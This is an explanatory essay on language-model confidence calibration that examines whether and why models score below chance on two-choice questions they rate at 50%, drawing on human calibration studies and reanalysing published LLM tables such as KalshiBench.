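# Why language models can score below chance on questions they rate as coin flips

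## What does it mean to score below chance at 50% confidence?

Calibration is how closely a respondent's confidence matches how often it is right. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. Psychologists have measured calibration in people for half a century, and computer scientists now measure it in large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Both groups of researchers often find overconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on six sets of questions. On average, the models reported 88% confidence in their favoured answer but were right 79% of the time.

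When a question has only two possible answers, 50% confidence is the low end of the scale and amounts to calling the matter a coin flip, so answers at that level should be right half the time. In some published results, language models are right less than half the time on two-choice questions they answer with about 50% confidence. We call this the dip. No published study seems to take the dip in language models as its main subject, so the evidence comes from calibration tables that researchers compiled for other purposes and from experiments on related problems.

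### From one question to a calibration curve

"Which city has more inhabitants? (a) Solingen or (b) Heidelberg" is a two-choice question with one right answer, so blind guessing succeeds half the time. Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz 300 questions of this kind and 50 general-knowledge questions. For each question, students marked an answer and their confidence in it on a seven-category scale from 50% to 100%. Confidence here means the probability a respondent gives that its chosen answer is right. The instructions told students to mark 50% if they had only guessed and 100% if they were absolutely certain.

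A single answer is almost no evidence of calibration, since answers given at 50% confidence are expected to be wrong half the time. Researchers therefore group answers with similar confidence into bins and compute each bin's accuracy. Of the Konstanz students' 27,999 usable answers, 5,166 were in the 100% bin, and 88.8% of those were right. The 61–70% bin held 3,506 answers, of which 65.6% were right, and the 50% bin held 8,178, of which 56.3% were right.

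The calibration curve plots each bin as a point, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. The students' 50% bin lies above the diagonal because they got slightly more than half of those answers right. When asked afterwards how many of those answers were right, they estimated 49.8%. The dip would also be a point at the left-hand end of the curve, but below the diagonal.

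The scale starts at 50% because someone who gives the chosen city only a 40% chance of being larger should switch to the other city, at 60%. When Gigerenzer and colleagues offered 47 other students a full scale from 0% to 100%, those students went below 50% for only 1.1% of their answers. So a bin that is right 41% of the time is odd in a way that an overconfident bin higher up is not, because a respondent who saw the true figure would change the answer instead of just lowering the confidence.

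Many studies of language models report only the expected calibration error, which cannot reveal the dip. This metric averages the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by bin size, so a 50% bin with 41% accuracy adds as much to it as a bin of the same size with 59%. Readers need a table of the bins or a plotted calibration curve to see the dip.

### Two readings of a model's confidence

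A student has one way to report confidence on such a test. With a language model, researchers can choose between two.

Stated confidence is a number that the model writes in its reply. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, for instance, used a prompt that asks for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". Token probability comes from the computation behind the reply. A model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. If the options carry the labels A and B, the researcher reads off the probabilities of the two letters and rescales them so that they add up to one:

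confidence in A = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B))

If a model puts 0.30 on "A", 0.20 on "B" and the rest on other tokens, rescaling the two to sum to 1 gives 60% confidence in A. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, rescaled answer probabilities this way for an earlier generation of models and found the results badly calibrated. A model may also favour one letter regardless of which answer it stands for. *BayesBench* (2026), a test in which models predict the flips of a coin with an unknown bias, deals with this by asking each question twice, with the labels swapped, and averaging the results.

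Stated confidence and token probabilities fill the 50% bin differently, because models tend to state round numbers. When Michael and colleagues asked for confidence in guesses about people's age at death, the models without a built-in reasoning stage stated a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their replies, whereas fewer than 1% of the token probabilities in the same study fell on such values. A bin of stated confidence therefore consists largely of answers rated at exactly 50%, while a bin of token probabilities contains values spread across a range, such as 50% to 55%.

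Token probability also depends on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and found a mean token score of 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Their scores are mostly for free-form answers and are not rescaled over two options, so the size of the jump may differ on two-choice questions, but a token probability is hard to interpret without its prompt. Changing the prompt can also change the answer. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), the prompt for stated confidence and the prompt for token probability led to the same option on only 73% of a set of multiple-choice questions in African languages, so each confidence has to be compared with the answer given under the same prompt.

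Some 50% figures do not mean "coin flip." *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports models' confidence in each of four mutually exclusive options. The four figures should add up to 100%, but the average totals ran from roughly 135% to 315%, depending on the method and on whether the prompt presented the answer as the user's or the model's own. So if a model states 50% for Solingen, we cannot infer what it would state for Heidelberg. A 50% can also come from a failed measurement. The *BayesBench* code returns exactly 0.5, with a warning flag, whenever "A" and "B" together hold less than 1% of the probability.

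### Chance with more than two options

Blind guessing on a question with K options is right one time in K, which is 50% for two options, 33% for three and 25% for four. A model that gives 50% confidence to its answers on four-choice questions and gets 41% of them right is overconfident, but it still does much better than chance. Scoring below the stated 50% is the same as scoring below chance only on two-choice questions, so a calibration table that pools questions with different numbers of options cannot show whether accuracy fell below chance.

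### Why a guesser cannot stay below half

Suppose a respondent knows nothing about German cities and flips a fair coin to decide which of two is larger. Each answer has a 50% chance of being right, even if the questions are hard or were chosen to trick people. A trick question works only on a respondent who follows its misleading hint, and the coin flip doesn't depend on the hint.

Luck can still push accuracy below half in a short run. Someone guessing on 100 coin flips will get 41 or fewer right about one time in 23, but someone guessing on 1,000 will almost never get 410 or fewer right. If accuracy stays below half over many answers, the choices must be negatively related to the truth, which means the respondent has information about the right answer but uses it backwards. Reversing every answer in a bin with 41% accuracy would give 59%, and one test of the explanations is based on the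 same idea.

In a small example from *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026), six models matched three handwritten answers about happiness to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer. One model, DeepSeek V4, labeled that answer correctly in 4 of 42 sessions, while random matching would get about 14 right. Formal prose usually suggests an older writer, but here that cue was misleading. The result comes from one text shown repeatedly, and the model's average confidence across the task was 88%, so it is not an example of below-chance accuracy at 50% confidence. But it shows how a model can score well below chance by following a cue that points to the wrong answer.

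The coin in this argument is fair, and a guesser need not be. Let q be the share of questions on which a respondent picks the first option and r the share on which the first option is right. If the picks have no connection with the truth, then

accuracy = 1/2 + 2(q − 1/2)(r − 1/2)

This equals one half if the respondent picks the first option half the time (q = 1/2) or if the first option is right half the time (r = 1/2). A respondent who always takes the first option, on a test where the first option is right 45% of the time, scores 45% without being misled by the content of any question. Asking every question in both orders removes this possibility. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) did this in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, where they asked models which of two rivers is longer or which of two cities is larger.

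The precaution matters more for language models than for students, because models are poor at picking at random. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked models to output "1" with 49% probability and "0" otherwise, and the models output "0" nearly every time. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered almost only "Tails" when simulating a fair coin in English, Chinese and Spanish, but leaned towards "Heads" in French.

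Balancing the order of the options and making the preferred word right half the time cancels the effect of a preference for a word or position, but may not cancel the effect of preferences about content. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) forced models to choose between two social groups, or between a stereotype and its opposite, in questions with no right answer. Some replies described the choice as random, but when the researchers swapped the order of the options, most models still chose the same content more often than a random picker would. Telling the models to answer at random helped some and not others. On one set of stereotype questions, it cut the gap between the two choices from 65 percentage points to 3 for gpt-oss-120B, but only from 61 to 59 for Llama 3.1 70B. These figures come from questions about bias put to models with public weights,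 so they do not transfer directly to questions about rivers, but they are a good reason to doubt that a model chose at random when it calls its answer a toss-up.

### The 50% bin as a mixture

A 50% bin can therefore hold two sorts of answer: pure guesses, which have no connection with the truth, and answers that lean on something, whether a half-remembered fact or a hunch about which name sounds bigger. Let g be the share of pure guesses and v the accuracy of the answers that lean on something. With the order of the options balanced, guesses are right half the time, and the accuracy of the whole bin, a, is

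a = g/2 + (1 − g)v

If g = 0.4 and v = 0.35, the guesses contribute 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and the other answers 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21, so 41% of the answers in the bin are right. The formula can be rearranged as a − 1/2 = (1 − g)(v − 1/2). The bin's accuracy is therefore below one half only if v is, and a larger share of guesses makes the shortfall smaller.

The same equation gives the v that a bin with 41% accuracy requires for any share of guesses:

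| Share of pure guesses (g) | Accuracy of the other answers (v) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 41% |
| 0.2 | 39% |
| 0.4 | 35% |
| 0.6 | 28% |
| 0.8 | 5% |

If four answers in five were real guesses, the rest would have to be wrong nearly every time to produce the dip, which is hard to believe of any ordinary set of questions. But if the model rarely guesses, a slight tendency toward wrong answers is enough. There is evidence that models seldom pick at random, so a dip can occur more easily than the phrase "coin flip" suggests. The bin's accuracy alone can't show what share of the answers were guesses, though, because many pairs of g and v give the same total. Even an accuracy of exactly 50% doesn't prove guessing, as Lee points out about a model whose overall score matched chance.

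The Konstanz students scored above chance, with 56.3% of their 50%-confidence answers right. The theory that Gigerenzer and colleagues were testing assumes that people choose at random, and report 50%, when nothing they know helps. If every answer in the bin were such a guess, half would be right, so some of the students' answers must have drawn on partial knowledge that helped. If 40% were guesses, for example, the rest were right about 60% of the time. One would expect partial knowledge to help, but a score below chance requires partial knowledge that leads to wrong answers more often than right ones.

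A below-chance score at 50% confidence has several possible explanations. The dip may come from how researchers grade and bin the answers, or from bad luck in a small bin. Models may rely on cues, such as a city's fame, that usually point to the right answer but mislead on these questions. Someone may have selected the questions because people or models get them wrong. For example, almost everyone wrongly picks New York when asked whether it or Rome is farther north, and psychologists have long disputed how much of human overconfidence comes from selecting such questions. Or the miscalibration may be real, so that even on ordinary questions a model gives 50% confidence to answers that are wrong more often than right. These explanations can combine. Selecting questions that a model got wrong tends to collect ones with misleading cues, and chance variation in a bin of sixty answers can then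 make the shortfall look larger than it is.

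## Do published results show the dip, or does the scoring create it?

Few papers on language models report what is needed to check for the dip, which is the accuracy and the number of answers in a bin near 50% confidence on a two-choice task. Two tables from 2025 and 2026 come close. Six of their seven bins near 50% have a printed figure below one half. But none of those figures is the accuracy of the answers the models chose, and only one can be converted into a rough estimate of that accuracy, 51%.

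### Published bins near 50% confidence

The larger table comes from KalshiBench, a forecasting test that uses questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade contracts on future events, such as who will win an election. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five models 300 of these yes-or-no questions. All the questions resolved in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the outcomes.

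The other table comes from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), in which a model compares two candidate answers, A and B, and gives a probability that A is better. The table covers 490 pairs, once with stated probabilities and once with token probabilities.

A third table could easily be mistaken for an example of the dip. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) gives bins for two models, Qwen and Jais, on medical multiple-choice questions. Some bins have a mean confidence of 27%. If these questions had only two options, the preferred one would have at least 50%, so they must have more than two.

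| Task and model | Mean probability in bin | Printed share | Answers in bin | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts, Claude Opus 4.5 | 56.6% | 35.3% | 34 | "yes" outcomes |
| Forecasts, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57.5% | 36.5% | 63 | "yes" outcomes |
| Forecasts, GPT-5.2 | 57.3% | 42.9% | 42 | "yes" outcomes |
| Forecasts, Qwen3-235B | 55.6% | 45.5% | 22 | "yes" outcomes |
| Forecasts, Kimi-K2 | 57.0% | 47.7% | 44 | "yes" outcomes |
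| Judging, stated | 43% | 53% | not given | wins for A |
| Judging, token probability | 50% | 38% | not given | wins for A |
| Medical, Qwen, English | 54.9% | 47.1% | 244 | right answers, more than two options |
| Medical, Qwen, Arabic | 54.9% | 52.8% | 477 | right answers, more than two options |
| Medical, Jais, English | 53.2% | 78.7% | 61 | right answers, more than two options |

The 47.1% accuracy in one medical bin is better than guessing when questions have more than two options, though it looks like a dip and is based on a fair number of answers. The other two medical bins near 50% are above one half.

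The judging table covers the right kind of question but doesn't give the number of pairs in each bin. If the token-probability bin held 50 pairs, luck alone would produce a result at least as far from 50% as 38% is about one time in eight. With 100 pairs, it would do so about one time in fifty. The bin also runs from 40% to 60%, so it mixes pairs where the model leaned towards A with pairs where it leaned towards B, and we can't work out from A's share of wins how often the model leaned the right way.

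In the neighbouring bins of that table, the model did worse than chance whichever option it favoured. Where the token probability of A averaged 69%, A won 36% of the time. Where it averaged 31%, A won 57%, so B, the model's preference, won at most 43%. Uneven outcomes alone cannot explain below-chance results on both sides. But these results occurred at about 69% confidence, not 50%, and without counts nobody can tell how much of this is noise. The stated probabilities do not show the same pattern, since B won up to 59% of the pairs in the corresponding bin where the model favoured B.

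*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) includes a curve that shows the opposite of a dip. Two Claude Sonnet models had to give their forecasts as narratives, and events they gave a 50% chance happened about 80% of the time.

The data best suited to this question probably come from Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*. They asked Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model with public weights, which of two cities has more inhabitants, using 50,000 comparisons like those the Konstanz students answered. The model was right 61.8% of the time. Among pairs with similar population ratios, accuracy rose with the gap between the model's scores for the two options, as it should if the gap measures evidence. They designed the study to test that relation, not to find out whether accuracy falls below one half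 when the gap is close to zero.

### What the KalshiBench column counts

Nel labels the share in each bin "accuracy", which makes the results look surprising. GPT-5.2 gave 104 of its 300 forecasts a number of 90 or more, and Nel lists their accuracy as 33.7% and calls it "worse than chance".

The column gives the share of questions in each bin that ended in "yes", not the model's accuracy. Multiplying each bin's share by its count and adding up the results gives 121 of 300 for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Nel reports that GPT-5.2 answered 65.3% of the questions correctly and Claude 69.3%, which would be 196 and 208 right answers. But both models answered the same questions, and 40% of those ended in "yes", which matches the total of 121. The totals for the other three models fit as well: 121 of 299 for DeepSeek, 120 of 297 for Qwen3 and 117 of 292 for Kimi.

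That would be sensible to measure if every number in the table were a probability of "yes". The prompt's first instruction was to answer yes or no and then give a number for "your confidence that the answer is 'yes'". But the prompt then described a model that is 70% confident as one that should be correct about 70% of the time, which is confidence in one's own answer. If a model gives an event a 5% chance, it should answer "no" under either instruction, but write 5 under the first and 95 under the second.

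GPT-5.2 seems to have reported confidence in its own answer, which the scoring program then probably read as the probability of "yes". Only one of its 300 numbers is below 50, so if they were probabilities of "yes", almost every event would be rated at least as likely as not. Yet GPT-5.2 answered "no" about 231 times and "yes" only about 69 times. These counts can be worked out from the overall accuracy and the F1 score that Nel reports for "yes", which combines the share of "yes" answers that were right with the share of "yes" outcomes that the model predicted. All but at most one of the "no" answers therefore came with a number of 50 or more. The explanation is an inference from the printed totals, not something Nel reports.

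A second table in the same paper supports this. GPT-5.2 is wrong on 27.7% of the answers it gives with above 90% confidence, so it is right on about 72%, which is overconfident but far better than chance. The second table evidently uses a different reading of the numbers. Claude's numbers average 44 in the first table, but its average confidence in the second is 73.8%. The first average becomes the second if a 5 is counted as 95% confidence in "no" and every other number below 50 is converted the same way.

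The second table also allows a partial correction. It gives each model's error rate above 70% confidence, so subtracting those errors from the model's total leaves the errors among answers with confidence between 50% and about 70%. The last column below shows the result.

| Model | Numbers of 50 or more | "Yes" answers | "Yes" outcomes in the 50–60% bin | Right answers at 50–70% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
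| Claude Opus 4.5 | 123 | 109 | 12 of 34 (35%) | 84 of 130 (65%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 257 | 96 | 23 of 63 (37%) | 80 of 150 (53%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 299 | 69 | 18 of 42 (43%) | 51 of 92 (55%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 180 | 72 | 10 of 22 (45%) | 50 of 83 (60%) |
| Kimi-K2 | 222 | 81 | 21 of 44 (48%) | 53 of 99 (54%) |

All five models gave a number of 50 or above more often than they answered "yes". The difference is 14 for Claude and more than 100 for each of the others. The bins of those four models therefore mix two kinds of number, so their 50–60% rows are almost useless for measuring accuracy. Across all five models, 84 of the 205 questions in the 50–60% row (41%) ended in "yes", nearly the rate for the whole test.

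In the last column, every model's accuracy is above one half. Four of the five are still somewhat overconfident, with a mean confidence of about 62% and accuracies of 53% to 60%. Claude is slightly underconfident, with 60% confidence and 65% accuracy. The confidence range is too wide to rule out a dip in its lower part, because a model could be right 45% of the time at 55% confidence and offset that with higher accuracy at 65% confidence. But the KalshiBench results show no dip when scored by the answers the models gave.

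The first table's mistaken reading also produced the paper's calibration error of 0.395 for GPT-5.2 and its conclusion that extended reasoning makes calibration worse. The model's average confidence was 80.1% and its accuracy 65.3%, a gap of about 15 points, not 40. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) already cites Nel's paper as evidence that leading models are systematically overconfident. The results still support that claim, but not the size of the effect Nel's paper reports.

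### How uneven outcomes create a one-sided dip

Claude seems to have followed the first instruction most of the time. It used the whole scale and gave 177 numbers below 50, so its middle bins are worth checking. The answer was "yes" for 12 of the 34 questions it rated at 50–60% and for 12 of the 36 it rated at 40–50%.

Suppose Claude answered "yes" whenever its number was 50 or more and "no" otherwise. Its hesitant "yes" answers would then be right 12 times out of 34 (35%) and its hesitant "no" answers 24 times out of 36 (67%). Together, that is 36 out of 70 (51%), or about chance. Scoring only the "yes" answers would show a large dip, while scoring only the "no" answers would make Claude look very underconfident.

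Uneven outcomes are enough to produce this. Suppose 40% of a set of questions end in "yes", and a forecaster who knows nothing about them gives numbers scattered at random around 50. About 40% of the questions will then end in "yes" both in the bin just above 50 and in the bin just below. The forecaster always leans "yes" in the upper bin, like a guesser who always takes the first option, and is right 40% of the time there, compared with 60% in the lower bin, where it leans "no". Accuracy over both bins is 50%, because "yes" and "no" answers are about equally common.

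The imaginary forecaster's mistake is not knowing that only 40% of such questions end in "yes". If it knew, it should write 40 and answer "no" every time, and it would be right 60% of the time. But not knowing the base rate is a different fault from having misleading information, and it doesn't require a misleading cue in any single question.

A test that is balanced overall can still be unbalanced within each topic. In KalshiBench, 60% of the 30 questions about companies ended in "yes", but only about 21% of the 24 questions about elections did. Separate calibration tables for each topic could show a dip above 50 for elections and below 50 for companies, even if the two topics together were balanced.

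Li and colleagues allowed for uneven outcomes when they tested six models on 3,000 questions from another exchange, Polymarket. They compared each model with a forecaster who always gives the true overall rate of "yes", using the Brier score, the average squared distance between the probability and the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"). Lower is better. Always saying 50% scores 0.25. Always giving the true rate scored 0.216 on the later questions, which implies that about 32% of them ended one way and 68% the other. A model can do worse than the true-rate forecast and still beat a constant 50%, as the smallest model, Qwen 7B, did with a score of 0.234.

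It is also legitimate to plot a calibration curve for the probability of "yes". *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) defines calibration this way, so that events given a probability p should happen in a share p of cases. But the dip concerns the chosen answer, so to look for it in such data, a researcher has to convert every probability below 50% into confidence in "no" before binning the answers.

The 51% for Claude assumes that it answers "yes" when its number is 50 or more and "no" when it is lower, which is not always true. Claude gave 123 numbers of 50 or more but only about 109 "yes" answers, so at least 14 of its "no" answers came with numbers of 50 or more. If there were exactly 14, the printed scores imply that 12 of them were right. If seven correct "no" answers were in the 50–60% bin, Claude's accuracy there would rise from 12 of 34 to 19 of 34, or 56%.

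Such mismatches are common in models. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, asked seven models for the probability of future events and then had them bet on the same events at given odds. In every condition, each model bet on the side favoured by its own probability at most 79% of the time. Most of the models didn't have this problem when they bet on a fair coin. The favoured side depended on the odds offered, not on whether the probability was above 50%, so the 79% figure doesn't carry over directly to KalshiBench. But the result makes it unwise to infer a model's answer from its stated probability when the answer is on record.

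### Small bins and the worst of many

Even if we take every hesitant "yes" from Claude at face value, 12 right out of 34 is weak evidence of below-chance accuracy. A fair coin gives 12 or fewer heads in 34 tosses about 6% of the time, and a result at least that far from the expected 17 in either direction about 12% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying accuracy is roughly 21% to 52%.

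Claude's forecasts for these 34 questions averaged 56.6%, so about 19 should have ended in "yes". Only 12 did, and a well-calibrated forecaster would see 12 or fewer only about 1% of the time. The bin is therefore decent evidence that Claude put the chance of "yes" too high on these questions, but poor evidence that it did worse than a coin. The two claims are easy to confuse because both rest on the same point below the diagonal.

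The odds change again if someone picked the bin because its score was low. Nel's table has 46 bins with at least one answer. With only ten bins of 34 coin tosses each, the chance that at least one has 12 heads or fewer is about 47%. To test for the dip, researchers have to choose the bin before they look at the results.

More answers do not help if the column measures something other than accuracy. In DeepSeek's bin, 23 of 63 outcomes were "yes", a share that differs from one half at the usual 5% threshold (p is about 0.04). A reader who mistook that share for accuracy would see a statistically significant dip, produced by a model that put most of its "no" answers on the "yes" side of the scale.

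### Where the bin begins and ends

A bin labelled 50–60% may contain few coin flips. In KalshiBench, the average confidence in that bin was between 55.6% and 57.5% for every model, so the answers mostly expressed a slight lean. An accuracy of 49% there would mean overconfidence of about seven points, but would be only one point below chance.

The number of bins also affects the result. With ten equal bins from 0% to 100%, 50% is the edge between two bins, while with fifteen it is the middle of a bin that runs from 46.7% to 53.3%. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), one confidence measure, taken from the model's internal activity, had a calibration error of 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten, on the same 842 questions. The error of stated confidence changed much less, from 0.037 to 0.033. These are averages over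 all bins, and a single bin can change more than the average.

Models tend to give round numbers, so many stated confidences may lie exactly on the edge. When the number is a probability of "yes", a reply of exactly 50 favors neither answer, so the scoring program has to choose one. Suppose a model replies exactly 50 to 100 questions, and the correct answer to 40 of them is "yes". A program that counts 50 as "yes" finds 40% accuracy, while one that counts only numbers above 50 as "yes" finds 60% accuracy for the same replies.

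### Ties and refusals

Graders can also push accuracy below one half by counting a non-answer as a wrong answer. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had models compare a good and a bad passage for the same search query, with the option to declare a tie. On one set of queries, Qwen preferred the good passage 50.6% of the time, called a tie 45.4% of the time and preferred the bad passage 4.0% of the time. Its accuracy is 50.6% if ties count as errors, 92.7% if they are excluded and 73.3% if they are split evenly. With ties counted as errors, a few more ties in place of correct choices would have put accuracy below one half, even though Qwen rarely preferred the bad passage.

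*PROOF* (Chetvergov, Solovev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score that fell below chance because of the grading. Its factual questions have between five and twelve options, including "I don't know", which is graded as wrong. Choosing at random would get 8.64% right. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 6.58% because it picked "I don't know" on most questions.

Neither result shows a dip at 50% confidence. The models in the passage test reported an average confidence of about 95% or more even when they were wrong, and the PROOF questions have more than two options. But ties and refusals are most likely when a model is least sure. If a two-choice test allowed them and counted them as errors, they would fall mostly in the lowest-confidence bin and lower its accuracy.

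### Confidences that add up to more than 100%

Some studies ask models for a separate confidence in each option and then score every option, not just the chosen one. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* uses this method to examine how models rate answers they would not have picked. The models' confidences across the options added up to well over 100%.

An invented two-choice example shows how such totals affect a calibration table. A model gives one option 70% and the other 50% on each of ten questions. The 70% option is right on six questions and the 50% option on the other four. The model would always choose the 70% option and be right 60% of the time. But the table's 50% bin has an accuracy of 40%, and it contains only answers the model would not choose.

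Rescaling the two figures to add up to 100% turns 70 and 50 into 58 and 42. This removes the false dip, because a rating of 42% with 40% accuracy is close to perfectly calibrated. The distortion is larger with four options. If a model gives each option 50%, the table would show 25% accuracy at 50% confidence because one option in four is right, even though the model doesn't favour wrong answers.

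### "50%" as "no idea"

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin argued in the 1990s that many survey respondents say "fifty-fifty" to mean that they have no idea, rather than to give a probability. Language models are trained on human text, so they could have learned to use the phrase the same way.

Saying "50%" to mean "no idea" does little harm on a two-choice question, because a respondent who then picks at random will be right about half the time.

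Using 50% to mean "I don't know" causes problems when chance is not one half. On a four-choice question, it looks like severe overconfidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tries to prevent this by telling the model, in its prompt for four-choice questions, that 50 means a coin flip and 25 means a random guess among the four options. Forecasts have the same problem. If a model writes 50 for every event it knows nothing about, and 40% of such events happen, the 50% bin will show 40%.

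A prompt can at least make clear what the probability refers to. For true-or-false questions, Michael and colleagues asked for "the probability that your answer is correct". In their sample reply, the model answers "False" to the claim that the Sahara is the largest desert in the world and gives a confidence of 0.85. Under KalshiBench's interpretation, that number would mean an 85% probability that the claim is true.

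### Scales that stop at 50%

Only the last measurement problem could create a dip from correctly scored answers. Suppose a student rating confidence on a 50–100% scale marks Heidelberg, then decides it has only a 30% chance of being right. If the student can't change the answer, the closest rating available is 50%. A 50% bin that includes such answers will be right less than half the time, even if the student's private confidence is perfectly calibrated.

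The full-scale test by Gigerenzer and colleagues suggests that such cases are rare in people. The researchers told students to keep their first choice and mark a number below 50% if they came to prefer the other option. Each of the 47 students answered 260 questions. Of these students, 22 never went below 50%, 11 did so once and 5 did so twice. One student did so 67 times, and excluding that student lowers the share of such answers from 1.1% to 0.6%.

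The full scale did not make the students less overconfident either. On general-knowledge questions, average overconfidence was 14.4 points with the full scale and 16.4 with the half scale. On randomly drawn pairs of cities, it was 3.7 and 1.8 points, respectively. These differences are small and go in opposite directions.

Gigerenzer and colleagues knew of only one other comparison of the two scales, a 1987 study by Ronis and Yates. About half of its participants used numbers below 50%, and they did so more often than the students in Konstanz. Ronis and Yates put this down to people misunderstanding the instructions or misusing the scale, and concluded that such answers had a negligible effect on calibration.

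A rough calculation supports their conclusion. In the first Konstanz experiment, about 29% of all answers were in the 50% bin. If 1.1% of all answers were hidden second thoughts, and all of those fell in that bin, they would make up about 4% of it. Even if they were all wrong, they would lower the bin's accuracy only from 50% to 48%. For accuracy to fall to 41%, almost a fifth of the bin's answers would have to be second thoughts that were all wrong.

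Models may rate their own chosen answers below 50% more often than students do, as the mismatches between their answers and their numbers suggest. Prompts for models often offer the full scale from 0 to 100%, as those of Nel and of Michael and colleagues do, so these low ratings should at least be visible. Their effect on the results depends on how the researcher scores them. Gigerenzer and colleagues recoded an answer of "a, 40%" as "b, 60%". A researcher who instead puts everything at or below 50% into one bin recreates the effect of a scale that stops at 50%. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 50%, of which 50 are right, and 20 answers at 30%, of which 6 are right. The combined bin has 56 right answers out of 120, or 47%. With recoding, the 20 answers move to the 70% bin, where 14 of them count as right, and accuracy in the 50% bin stays at 50%.

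## Can random error in confidence explain it?

Random error in confidence raises accuracy at the 50% end of the scale, so it doesn't explain the dip below chance. Psychologists call this kind of error response error. A student who privately thinks an answer has a 70% chance of being right may still mark 60% or 80%, because it is hard to turn a feeling into an exact number. This can make people look overconfident at some levels of confidence and underconfident at others, even if their private judgments are perfectly calibrated.

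### How random error tilts the calibration curve

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, started from two lines of research that seemed to contradict each other. One found that people's probability judgments were too cautious, while the other found that people were overconfident. Erev and colleagues showed that a single model could produce both results. In the model, a person has an accurate private probability and reports it with random error:

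reported confidence = private confidence + random error

In an invented example with a lot of random error, a respondent gives 600 answers, 100 at each private confidence level from 50% to 100% in ten-point steps. The respondent's private confidence is perfectly calibrated. Half of the reported confidence levels match the private ones, and the other half are random, spread evenly over the six levels.

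Each reported level then contains 50 faithful reports and 50 random ones. The random ones have an average private confidence of 75%, so 75% of them are right at every level. Of the 100 answers reported at 50%, 25 of the faithful ones and 37.5 of the random ones are right, or 62.5% in all.

| Reported confidence | Accuracy without error | Accuracy with error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 60% | 60% | 67.5% |
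| 70% | 70% | 72.5% |
| 80% | 80% | 77.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 82.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 87.5% |

The error has flattened the curve but left its midpoint at 75%. The respondent now looks underconfident when its stated confidence is low and overconfident when it is high, though average confidence and average accuracy are both still 75%.

Sorting the same answers by their true chance of being right reverses the pattern. The real coin flips get an average reported confidence of 62.5%, and the answers certain to be right get 87.5%, so the respondent looks overconfident about coin flips and underconfident about certainties. Budescu and Johnson (2011), in *A model-based approach for the analysis of the calibration of probability judgments*, treat sorting by true chance and sorting by reported confidence as two distinct types of calibration. The dip belongs to the second type, in which researchers group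 answers by reported confidence and then check how many are right.

Real response errors are smaller than in this example. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, fitted an error model to almost 40,000 two-choice answers from their Uppsala laboratory. The best-fitting version had an error variance of 0.02 (a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points) and closely matched the observed calibration curve. They point out that such error raises accuracy above 50% in the 50% category and lowers it below 100% in the 100% category, and that calibration studies routinely find both.

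The Konstanz students show the same pattern. On the randomly drawn pairs of cities, their average confidence of 70.8% nearly matched their accuracy of 71.7%. But Gigerenzer and colleagues found that the students were underconfident at the low end of the scale and overconfident at the high end, where only 90.8% of the "absolutely certain" answers were right.

### Why response error cannot cause the dip

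Suppose private confidence is calibrated. Suppose also that the respondent always picks the option that seems more likely, so private confidence is never below 50%. Finally, suppose the error is random, meaning it is unrelated to whether the answer is right.

Response error then moves answers between bins without changing whether they are right. Each answer that lands in the 50% bin still has at least a 50% chance of being right. The bin's expected accuracy is the average of those chances, so it cannot be below 50%.

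For example, suppose a bin has 100 answers reported at 50%. Sixty are real coin flips, thirty have a private confidence of 60%, and ten have a private confidence of 70%. The expected number of right answers is 30 + 18 + 7 = 55, or 55%.

The argument holds for errors of any size, even if they lean in one direction. If an underconfident respondent marks 50% for every answer, accuracy in the 50% bin equals accuracy on the whole test, which is at least one half. The argument also holds for an overconfident respondent who adds ten points to every confidence rating.

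Response error of the size found in Uppsala is large enough to produce the Konstanz students' 56.3% accuracy at 50% confidence. If private confidences were spread evenly over the six levels, and errors that would go past either end of the scale stopped there, about 57% of the answers reported at 50% would be right. The close match is partly luck, because the even spread is only an assumption. The 56.3% also combines the pairs of cities with the general-knowledge questions, and accuracy may have been lower on the general-knowledge questions.

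Luck can still produce a low score in a small bin, but response error makes this less likely. With the mixture above, 41 or fewer right answers out of 100 would occur about one time in 300, compared with one in 23 for pure guessing.

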